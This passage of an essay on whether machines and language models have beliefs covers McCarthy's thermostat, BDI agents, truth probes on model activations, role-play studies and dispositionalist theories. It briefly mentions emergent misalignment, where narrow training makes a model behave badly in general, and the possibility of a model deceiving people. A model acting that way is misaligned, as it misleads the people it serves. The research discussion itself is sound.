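His simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs and one goal. The beliefs are that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK, and the goal is that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it itself believes. It also doesn't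 understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" is part of our language, not the thermostat's.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs the vocabulary of belief to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. The vocabulary is more useful for larger systems, such as a computer shared by many users. If it refuses to run a user's program, it may "believe" that the user has used up their quota or has just had a turn. A technician can often test these hypotheses while knowing little about the code. Even with all the code, simulating it could be a billion times too slow.

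To make such descriptions precise, McCarthy proposed two kinds of definition. The first is *definition relative to an approximate theory*, for concepts that are clear only within a simplified picture of the world. Two ski instructors may disagree about whether a pupil would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees. A film of the fall can settle the matter because their shared theory of skiing treats bending the knees and shifting weight as separate variables, so they can imagine changing one alone. Similarly, an engineer may say that the nursing robot would have gone to the cabinet if it had believed the pills were there. In a theory where the robot's destination depends on its belief, its goal and its battery level, evaluating this claim means changing the belief and keeping the other two fixed. A complete physical description of the robot gives no single way to change only the belief,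 because it doesn't divide the robot's parts into beliefs and goals.

McCarthy's other proposal is *second-order structural definition*. For one particular machine, an engineer can write a predicate B(s, p), which is true if the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s. For the thermostat this takes three lines. McCarthy thought it impossible to write one such predicate for every machine. He instead defined a test for predicates, β(W, M, B), which is true if B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. A good B should meet several criteria:

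- The beliefs include the obvious consequences of some of the others, and are as consistent as possible.
- New beliefs come from observation, communication or inference, and don't change too quickly.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
- B ascribes no more beliefs than it needs to, so a stone gets none.

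The machine believes p if p counts as a belief under every reasonably good belief predicate B. McCarthy compared this to solving a cryptogram, where two different solutions could both fit but almost never do unless the text is very short. The thermostat is simple enough to allow more than one interpretation, like a very short text. McCarthy noted that one could equally ascribe to it a belief about the current temperature and another about what the temperature should be.

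McCarthy's criteria resemble Lewis's platitudes, and both he and Lewis assess a whole set of states together. But McCarthy did not require the machine to contain anything corresponding to the sentences in B, which brings him closer to the interpretationists.

### Searle's complaint

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, which introduced the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle (1980) treated the claim that thermostats have beliefs as a sign of serious error. He wrote that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and that a piece of metal on the wall is not a candidate for having them. He argued that we talk as if thermostats had beliefs because tools extend our own purposes. He added that if thermostats have beliefs then minds are everywhere, whereas a science of the mind is supposed to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers.

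In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that he had never meant that all machines have beliefs. He argued that ascribing beliefs to telephones, light switches and calculators doesn't help us express what we know about them, but that ascribing them to a thermostat sometimes does. For example, a child who hears that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot can work out that the furnace will turn off. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need the system for them alone.

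McCarthy could also have answered Searle's objection that minds would be everywhere. He ascribes mental qualities one at a time, so a thermostat can have three beliefs but lack inference, doubt and everything else on Searle's list. A science of the mind could still study which systems have which qualities.

These replies show that the description is useful, but Searle can accept that and still call it a metaphor. McCarthy's standard of legitimacy, that the ascription convey the same information about a machine as about a person, is harder to meet. If a visitor believes that the ward is too hot, we expect her to open a window, take off her jumper or complain to a nurse, depending on what else she wants and believes. If the thermostat believes it, we expect only that the heat will go off. The ascription conveys much less about the thermostat than about the visitor, so it is legitimate only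 in a very weak sense.

### Belief-desire-intention agents

Some engineers have built the roles into their programs as separate parts. The best-known design, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of plans. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman argued that intentions are not just combinations of beliefs and desires. People don't have time to reweigh all their options at every moment. Once a woman intends to catch the nine o'clock train, she stops comparing trains, works out how to reach the station, and turns down a meeting at 9:15. She reconsiders only if something important changes.

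The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this into a logic in 1991. It has operators for belief, goals and intention, each with its own accessibility relation, and each possible world is a tree of branching futures. Its axioms require an agent's goals to be futures that it believes are open to it, and its intentions to be among its goals. The agent need not intend side effects, so a robot can intend to drive down a corridor and believe that this will wake a patient without intending to wake anyone. The logic can also express how firmly an agent holds to its plans. For example, a "single-minded" agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible.

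Proving theorems in this logic would take a robot far too long. In *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995), Rao and Georgeff therefore described a simpler program, which keeps its beliefs, goals and intentions in separate data structures and chooses from a library of ready-made plans. They had used agents of this kind in an air-traffic management system that was being tested at Sydney airport.

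Suppose that a hospital's delivery robot has two plans for taking medicine to ward 3. One uses the lift and requires the belief that the lift works. The other uses a ramp and requires the belief that the ramp is clear. The robot has both beliefs when the pharmacy asks for a delivery, and its program runs through this loop:

1. *Generate options.* Both plans suit the request, and the robot has the beliefs that they require, so both are options.
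2. *Deliberate.* The program chooses the lift, which is faster.
3. *Update intentions.* It adds the lift plan to the robot's intentions.
4. *Execute.* The robot carries out the next step of the plan and collects the medicine.
5. *Get new events.* The lift sends a fault signal, and the program replaces "the lift works" with "the lift is broken".
6. *Drop whatever has succeeded.* The medicine is not yet in ward 3, so the goal stays.
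7. *Drop whatever is impossible.* The lift plan can no longer work, so the program deletes it.

The program then starts again at step 1. It still has the goal, but now only the ramp plan meets its conditions, so the robot takes the ramp.

The belief component has much of the role that the toy theory gives belief. Sensors change it, much as the first platitude requires, and it combines with goals to produce action, as the fourth requires. The agent also uses it to decide when to give up a plan, a function that Bratman stressed and the toy theory left out.

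But the basic design drops the second platitude, inference from one belief to another. Rao and Georgeff restricted the stored beliefs to definite facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if", so the robot can't record that either the lift or the ramp is out of use. It also can't hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. Its general knowledge is in the plans, where it is harder to correct. The lift plan works only if the lift stops at ward 3, but the robot has no belief that it does, so if the hospital changes the lift, a programmer has to notice and rewrite the plan. Later systems restored some of what was missing. Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents, lets programmers add inference rules and records whether each belief came from perception, from another agent or from the agent itself.

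### Too many believers or too few

Functionalists have to say how much of the role a state must play to be a belief, and Block argued that they will go wrong whatever they say. If they describe the role loosely, they attribute minds to things that have none, which he calls liberalism, and if they describe it in detail, they exclude creatures that do have minds, which he calls chauvinism.

Block's example of liberalism is the economy of Bolivia. Suppose the functional description of a person mentions only inputs, outputs and internal states, without saying what the inputs and outputs are like. A rich enough sheik could then take control of Bolivia's finances and arrange them so that money coming in, money going out and various economic quantities are related in the same way as his own inputs, outputs and mental states. The economy would fit the description, but Block takes it as certain that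 it would have no mental states.

One can rule out Bolivia by requiring the inputs to be light on the eyes and the outputs to be movements of the arms and legs. But that also excludes an intelligent creature shaped like a snake, or one that communicates by magnetic fields. It could even exclude some people. Block imagines someone so badly burned that he can communicate only in Morse code, by thinking exciting or dull thoughts that show up in a recording of his brain activity.

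Defining belief by roles taken from cognitive science makes the chauvinism worse. Block describes Martians who trade with us, watch our films and study our scientific journals, as we study theirs. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work quite differently from ours, perhaps relying on memory where ours rely on computation. It would be absurd to conclude that the Martians don't believe their own scientific results. A psychology that covered every thinking creature would solve the problem, but Block saw no way to know whether one is possible. He presented this as a challenge to functionalists, not a refutation.

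Language models face the same difficulty. A model that receives only text does not satisfy the platitude about open eyes, however it works internally. If the platitudes are loosened so that any input can replace eyes and any output can replace action, far simpler programs may satisfy them too.

The dilemma is most serious for someone who wants a sharp line between believers and everything else. Lewis's "close enough" already makes the line vague, and McCarthy wanted belief to cover a family of cases. Block himself suggested that a psychology of many species might need a family of belief-like concepts. Listing the parts of the role that the delivery robot's states play is more informative than arguing over whether they are beliefs. The list doesn't answer Block's question about what all believers have in common, but engineers often don't need that answer.

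### What the label proves

The delivery robot's program contains a component called "beliefs", but the name is not evidence that the robot believes anything. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against this kind of inference in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He complained that programmers name parts of their programs after the abilities they hope to produce. Someone who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott advised calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still thinks it understands.

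Lewis's method replaces "belief" in a theory with X, much as someone might rename the robot's beliefs G0034 and its goals G0035 in its code. A stranger reading the renamed code can still find out that the lift's signals change G0034, and that the robot's route depends on G0034 and G0035 together. G0034 therefore plays part of the role of belief whatever it is called, while a log file that the program never reads does not, even if it is called "beliefs".

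McCarthy hoped that, for a program designed to reason with stored sentences, his criteria would identify those sentences as its beliefs. He said he would be somewhat embarrassed if an entirely different set met the criteria equally well. This could easily happen in a badly maintained robot. Suppose a programmer makes the route planner read from a separate map, which the sensors also update, but leaves the old list of beliefs in place. The map now plays the role of belief, even though the list is still labelled as the robot's beliefs. If a technician corrects the list, the robot will still go to the broken lift. A language model's activations have no such labels, so researchers who look for beliefs there have to start from the role.

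## Looking for beliefs inside language models

Researchers who look for beliefs in activations usually start from one part of belief's role, which is that beliefs about simple matters tend to be true. If a language model believes that Paris is in France and that Rome is in Italy, its activations for those two sentences may share something that its activations for false sentences lack. Researchers try to find it by training a probe on the activations alone.

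### How a truth probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) follow a typical procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. One of the models they study is Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, and label them. One of their datasets has 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true.
2. Run each sentence through the language model. At one chosen layer, record the 4,096 activations for the last token. In these models a token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole sentence.
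3. Fit the probe to 70% of the sentences.
4. Test it on the other 30%, and then on sentences of other kinds.

The probe is a short formula:

p = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations for a sentence, μ is the average of those lists over the training sentences, and w is a list of weights. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w until p is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. Researchers call w a "truth direction" because p is higher the further a sentence's activations lie in that direction.

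Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark introduced a simpler method, mass-mean probing, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). It finds a "truth direction" by subtracting the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 2) for false ones. The truth direction is then (2, −1), and the overall average is (2, 1.5). A new sentence with activations (2.5, 1) differs from the overall average by (0.5, −0.5). The dot product of this difference and the truth direction is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1.5. The logistic function σ converts 1.5 to about 0.82, so the probe classifies the sentence as true.

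A flexible enough probe might find a pattern in any large set of numbers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by training four kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. On statements about animals, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and all scored 1.0 with the real weights, so they were detecting something the model had learned.

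Still, the model may not use what the probe finds. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means changing the activations while the model processes a sentence, letting the later layers run as usual, and seeing whether the output changes. In the toy example, subtracting the truth direction changes the sentence's activations from (2.5, 1) to (0.5, 2), which lowers the probe's score from 0.82 to 0.03. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true or false, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" with and without steering. Their results gave causal evidence that the direction affects the answer.

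Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way that training on text could produce a truth direction, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones, a network that detects a false statement can better predict the text that follows. The researchers trained a single-layer transformer on such data. It memorised individual facts within a few steps and, over a longer period, learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions.

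### The trouble with "not"

The early probes seemed very successful. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published results for 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe on five of these subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning facts about the subjects it was trained on.

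In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and noticed that the statements included almost no negations. They wrote some negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested probes from three late layers on them.

| Subject | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on other negations |
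|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% correct | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The first set of probes was wrong more often than right on negated scientific facts, where guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The probes in the last column were trained on the plain version of every negated statement in the test, as well as on negated statements about the other subject, but they still did little better than chance. Whatever the probes had detected matched truth in the original sentences but no longer did so reliably when "not" was added.

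Collin Burns and colleagues had developed a probe that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If p⁺ is the probe's score for the statement and p⁻ its score for the negation, training reduces this quantity:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is large if the scores don't sum to 1, so it enforces the negation rule for credences. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would satisfy the rule. But a probe can also reduce the total to zero by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by adjusting the activations to hide which sentences were negated. The adjustment didn't work when Levinstein and Herrmann used the method on LLaMA 30B. At the last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones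 0.04, although about half of each were true. Its accuracy at the three layers ranged from 50% to 57%.

Even a successful probe of this type could not measure credence. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy the negation rule, but they make the second term of the loss 0.16, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 make it only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, however unsure the model is.

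### Four conditions

These failures led the same two philosophers to ask what a probe should look for. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

| Condition | What it requires | Where it comes from | What else could meet it |
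|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs that researchers read off are mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer | The principle of charity | Whether scientists accept the statement |
| Coherence | Related statements get consistent scores, including rewordings and combinations with "and" and "or" | Decision theory, formal epistemology and theories of interpretation | Whether the statement is true in some other possible world |
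| Uniformity | The same way of reading the representation works for every subject | Practical need | Whether the sentence contains "not" |
| Use | The model uses the representation as it would use a belief when it produces output | Everyday psychology and decision theory | An assumption adopted for one task |

The principle of charity comes from Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Someone interpreting a stranger's language has to assume that the stranger is right about most obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Otherwise, the interpreter can't connect the stranger's words to the world. Similarly, researchers have to start with statements that the model ought to know. They can't use "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because nobody can label these with confidence. Accuracy is therefore a weak test by itself, because many other properties correlate with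 truth on the statements that remain.

Researchers can test whether a model's credences are coherent even when nobody knows the answer. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model's credences in the two possibilities should sum to 1. But a complete description of any possible world is coherent, however different that world is from ours. A model could represent what is true in a novel as consistently as what is true in the real world.

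Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity, meaning that a model represents truth in the same way across subjects. This requirement doesn't come from the philosophy of belief, and they acknowledge that it conflicts with theories on which beliefs need no particular internal form. They include it because a probe that works on cities and numbers is useful only if it also works on questions whose answers nobody has checked. A network that stored truth differently for each subject might still track truth, but it would have no single representation for researchers to read. Whether a model appears uniform depends on our methods as much as on the model, since a better decoder could reveal uniformity that a linear probe misses.

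Use is the condition closest to a functional role. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Suppose researchers shift the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards representing it as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. Such tests are hard to design in general, because what a belief does depends on the rest of the system. For example, true beliefs are equally useful to a model whether it is trying to inform people or deceive them.

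They leave out any condition on how beliefs change over time. Philosophers disagree more about such conditions, and in 2024 researchers had no good way to test them with probes.

### What later probes found

Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, so that one direction separates true statements from false ones. But they found that statements about cities and their negations could have different truth directions, which counts against uniformity and coherence.

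Bao and colleagues argued that the early failures had more to do with the models than with the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. This is a low bar, since guessing would score about 0.5. The probes failed for all six subjects on Llama 2 7B, but succeeded for four on Llama 3.1 8B, five on Llama 3.1 70B, and all six on the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions.

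The choice of layer matters too. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes from layers 4 to 10 classified plain statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. We would expect this if the early layers encode the link between Paris and France but not yet the effect of "not". By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

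The harder tasks produced less uniform results. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" classified city statements with an average AUROC of 0.96, so it transferred well between unrelated subjects. But probes trained on simple facts did badly on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The models had between 2 and 9 billion weights, so larger ones may do better.

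Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They probed both the activations that pass from layer to layer and individual attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another.

- *Accuracy* was strong in large models.
- *Use* was also strong, in that steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did.
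- *Coherence* was only moderate.
- *Uniformity* depended on the training data, and probes trained on diverse subjects found directions that were consistent across them.

The results for single heads were particularly good. Mendozza and Søgaard take them as evidence that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories, such as a minimal form of functionalism. This seems reasonable if a theory requires only states with roughly the right causes and effects. Changing the direction changes the output, but a more demanding functionalist would also want to know whether the direction combines with something like a goal, as in the umbrella example.

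Moderate coherence is also less of a problem than it may seem. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the beliefs measured in its experiments were rarely exactly coherent, but usually needed only modest adjustments to become so.

### Whether models believe the parts they play

A language model playing Charles Darwin can insist that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance nineteenth-century physicists believed in. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes to test whether playing such a role changes what a model represents as true.

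They chose ten historical figures and five typical characters from past periods. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They fitted their probes to 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. They scaled the scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

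The researchers put Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B into character in several ways. The simplest was a prompt describing the person, which led Llama to identify itself as the character every time. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers written in character. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, trains a model on the character's outlook and on descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, they included "emergent misalignment", where training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

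They then challenged the models' false claims with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked other questions whose answers depended on those claims, adapting tests from research on implanted facts. Llama's results after the three kinds of training were:

| Training | Rise in probe score of false claims | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
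| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the probe figure is for statements such as denials of historical atrocities, while the other figures cover a wider range of falsehoods.

Prompting and the lighter fine-tuning therefore changed what the model said much more than what it represented as true. After the lighter fine-tuning, Llama defended 64.9% of true statements that its character would have accepted, so it wasn't simply backing down whenever somebody objected. It often withdrew a false claim while staying in character. Playing the character still had some effect on the probe's scores, which fell for both kinds of false statement but fell less for those the character would have believed.

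The results of Open Character Training are harder to interpret. The training made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. New probes fitted to the trained models gave lower scores to truths that the characters would have rejected, but the original probe, fitted before the training, did not. Because the training had rotated the truth direction, the original probe may no longer have been measuring the same thing.

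The probe's score also predicted behaviour, but weakly. After the lighter fine-tuning, Llama defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above.

### What else a probe might be tracking

Probes may detect plausibility or common opinion instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would separate the statements in the usual datasets as well as truth does, including "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their own probes might be tracking coherence or likelihood, and one of their results suggests that plausibility does matter. The false claims that the characters would have believed scored 0.43 after the lighter fine-tuning of Llama. Training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before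 it, far above ordinary false statements. The chat format may explain some of this, since it shifts all the scores.

Researchers can partly address this worry by choosing statements for which the properties differ. Common misconceptions, for example, separate truth from popularity. But researchers can't separate every pair of properties this way. To distinguish "true" from "accepted by scientists", they would need statements that scientists are wrong about, and somebody would have to know the correct labels.

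A probe trained to predict the truth can also miss what the model believes, because it will use any information in the activations that improves its accuracy, whether or not the model treats that information as true. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his uncle's opinions, but they are not his uncle's beliefs. The uncle buys shares according to his own forecasts, so a test for belief has to check whether the model uses a representation as well as whether the representation is accurate.

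Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, object more specifically that probes for correctness in question answering mainly detect how likely the model is to give an answer. An answer's "answer basin" is the set of all continuations that lead to it, and the basin's mass is their total probability. The share of samples that give the answer is an estimate of this mass.

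Correct answers usually have more mass than wrong ones, so the researchers tested whether probes were tracking correctness or mass. They used four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families and three sets of questions, on science, social bias and safety. They trained some probes on pairs of answers in which the correct one had more mass, and others on pairs in which the wrong one had more. In both cases, they labeled the correct answer "correct". On the same new questions, the first group picked correct answers more often than a simple baseline, which chooses the answer to whose words the model assigns the highest probability. The second group did worse than the baseline. The researchers also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the one that had more mass as the positive example. These probes still tended to pick correct answers, and beat the baseline on the science and safety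 questions.

Steering followed the same pattern. With Gemma 3 4B, a change meant to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, already had more probability mass.

A defender of probes could reply that a model's likely answers are a large part of what it believes. If the question is where the pills are, a dispositionalist would expect the model's likely answer to match its belief, and a mistaken model should put more probability on the wrong answer. But the two differ when a model plays a part. Llama in character readily asserted claims that the probe still scored well below true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the direction separating what a character would believe from what it would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. Their probes therefore seem to track more than what the model would say in character. Yu and colleagues studied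 answers to questions rather than isolated statements, so this does not refute their work.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed some other shortcuts. They added "True" or "False" after a model's own answer and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was right. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with a right and a wrong label, so the probe couldn't rely on the answer's length or style alone. They tested three models of 2 to 3 billion weights. Flexible probes trained on one set of trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third. These probes beat linear probes in five of six tests, which suggests that one direction misses part of the signal. But this design doesn't exclude Yu and colleagues' explanation, because a probe could succeed by detecting whether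 "True" follows an answer to which the model gives a high probability.

### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that even probes that tracked truth well could distinguish belief from similar attitudes. Their main example is acceptance, which can guide action without belief. A nurse may doubt that a patient is allergic to penicillin but accept that he is when choosing a drug. If a researcher later asks how many of her patients have the allergy, she may not count him.

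Accepted propositions can be true, they have to be fairly consistent with one another, they can concern any subject, and they guide action. A representation of what a model accepts could therefore meet all four conditions. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance on the grounds that beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the evidence and the stakes separately and see how the system responds. Friedman and Duede also argue that someone with fragmented beliefs might draw on different ones in different situations, so a probe used in only one situation would miss some of them.

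Herrmann and Levinstein gave a reason to look for beliefs in a model's activations rather than its behaviour. Offering a model bets reveals little because it can't collect winnings, and in 2024 they thought its behaviour was too limited to support conclusions about stable beliefs. Researchers can, however, read and change every activation. Their point about behaviour is weaker now that language models work as agents, choosing actions and dealing with the results.

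Probes and behavioural tests can also be used together. Researchers could tell a model that an error about the allergy would be harmless, then that it would be fatal, and compare the probe's scores. They would need to interpret the scores carefully, because Poulis and colleagues found that just adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees. A changed score might therefore mean that the model had stored the same attitude in a different form. To rule this out, researchers would have to fit and test a probe in each context and compare its scores with the model's behaviour in that context.

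### Keeping a log of attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious aim, which he calls propositional interpretability. Researchers would explain an AI system in terms of its propositional attitudes, and ideally build a "thought logger" that records the important ones as they change. For a nursing robot, part of the log might read:

| Time | Attitude | Proposition | Strength |
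|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Believes | The pills are in the drawer | 0.9 |
| 14:02 | Believes | The patient thinks the pills are in the cabinet | 0.8 |
| 14:03 | Wants | The patient has the pills | High |

A truth probe does only a small part of this. The researcher supplies a proposition as a sentence, and the probe returns a score for it. A logger would have to identify which propositions matter at 14:02 without being given them, and determine whether the robot believes, wants or merely accepts each one. To produce the second line, it would also need a way to read the robot's model of someone else's beliefs.

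Chalmers's proposal to log an AI system's attitudes assumes that those attitudes are stable enough to record and that some theory connects the system's activations to particular propositions. Without such a theory, nobody could tell, for example, whether a state means that some pills are in a drawer or that the nurses' notes list them there. Chalmers does not require each attitude to be a separate item inside the machine, so a log could include tacit beliefs. But a system's tacit beliefs are endless, so the log would need a criterion for leaving some out.

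## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Chalmers's log requires a theory that connects a system's internal states to propositions. Dispositionalists don't need one, because they hold that what people believe depends on what they tend to do, think and feel, regardless of what inside them produces those tendencies.

Gilbert Ryle gave an influential early version in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his example, a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin readily says so, agrees with others who say so and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. Some items on this list are partly experiences, although philosophers usually read Ryle as a behaviourist. Schwitzgebel gives experience a central place in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000). On his account, each belief has a dispositional stereotype, the cluster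 of tendencies that people associate with having it. These tendencies can be behavioural, experiential or cognitive. For example, someone who believes that the pills are in the drawer tends to go there for them, to feel surprise if it is empty and to conclude that the pills are not in the cabinet.

To have a belief is to match its cluster of tendencies closely enough, in the respects that matter at the time. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient, and anyone who understands the belief can think of more that belong in the cluster.

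Each tendency holds only if other things are equal. Suppose Joe has beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer a guest any, or even to admit that he has it. His stinginess excuses his denial, so the denial doesn't count against his believing that the beer is there. Excused lapses usually occur only in narrow circumstances. Joe, for example, will go to the fridge once the guest leaves. But Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can turn this into a rule for telling excused lapses from unexcused ones, and thinks we rely on practised judgement.

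### In-between belief

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) discuss Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, a white, politically liberal professor. She sincerely says that all races are equally beautiful and criticises conventional standards of beauty, but in tests she responds more favourably to pictures that fit conventional standards of white beauty.

What Juliet says and how she argues match the stereotype for believing in equal beauty, but her quick reactions do not. A middling credence would not describe her, because someone with a credence of 0.6 would hedge whenever the subject came up. Juliet argues without any doubt and then reacts as if she had never held the view.

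For Schwitzgebel, once we have described all of a person's tendencies, there is nothing more to find out about what she believes. Whether to say she believes in equal beauty depends on why we want to know. "Yes" is good enough for predicting her side in a debate, but not for deciding whether to choose her as a judge for a portrait competition.

In-between belief can occur without prejudice or self-deception. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ellen, who learned Spanish at school, readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man.

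### What produces the pattern

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, think we still have to find out what produces the tendencies. On their view, someone like Juliet stores an egalitarian belief and a racist one in separate fragments of memory. She draws on the egalitarian belief when she speaks and plans, and the racist one affects low-level behaviour, such as crossing the street to avoid someone. Moore and Botterill also favour stored representations, but think Juliet's reactions come from an unconscious state of a different kind from her stated belief. Her behaviour, as described, fits both explanations.

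Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite evidence from simpler tasks. People told to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the "non-diamonds and non-hearts". Both groups end up with the same pile, so the disposition to make it should be the same in both. If people represent the task in a language-like form, the difference makes sense, because the second group has to process two negations. A dispositionalist can add slowness to the second group's profile, but that only restates the result without explaining it.

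They also argue that dispositions can't cause actions by themselves. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a disposition to go to the drawer likewise needs a mental event to trigger it. The natural candidate is the activation of a stored representation.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel replies that he has no objection to studying the mechanisms, but he thinks this gives us a science of human or mammalian minds, not an account of belief in general. Finding the brain mechanism behind extraversion would be interesting, but someone with the same tendencies and a different mechanism would be just as extraverted. Similarly, suppose that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and that Jordan has all the same tendencies but a different internal architecture. If we reserved "belief" for Trina's state, we would soon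 need another word for what the two share, and that word would be more useful. He also points out that dispositions can explain events, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

This is a good reply to anyone who says belief requires a human architecture. It doesn't explain the card sorting, but Schwitzgebel could accept that representations explain people's dispositions while denying that belief consists in representations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this compromise because they think belief is whatever best explains its effects.

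### Beliefs with no typical behaviour

Moore and Botterill object that most beliefs have no stereotype, since behaviour also depends on a person's other mental states. Most people who believed a cup contained hemlock would not drink it, but Socrates believed this and drank it. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena leads to almost nothing, except saying so when one wants to be informative. On their view, the belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to have a stereotype only because so many people want similar things.

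Schwitzgebel's later paper suggests an answer, although it doesn't discuss their paper. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous will normally avoid them, but might wear a pair to put off an unwanted suitor. Schwitzgebel counts the tendency to wear them in that situation as part of the profile rather than an exception to it. The profile then covers what a believer would do given many different desires, so Socrates can fit it too.

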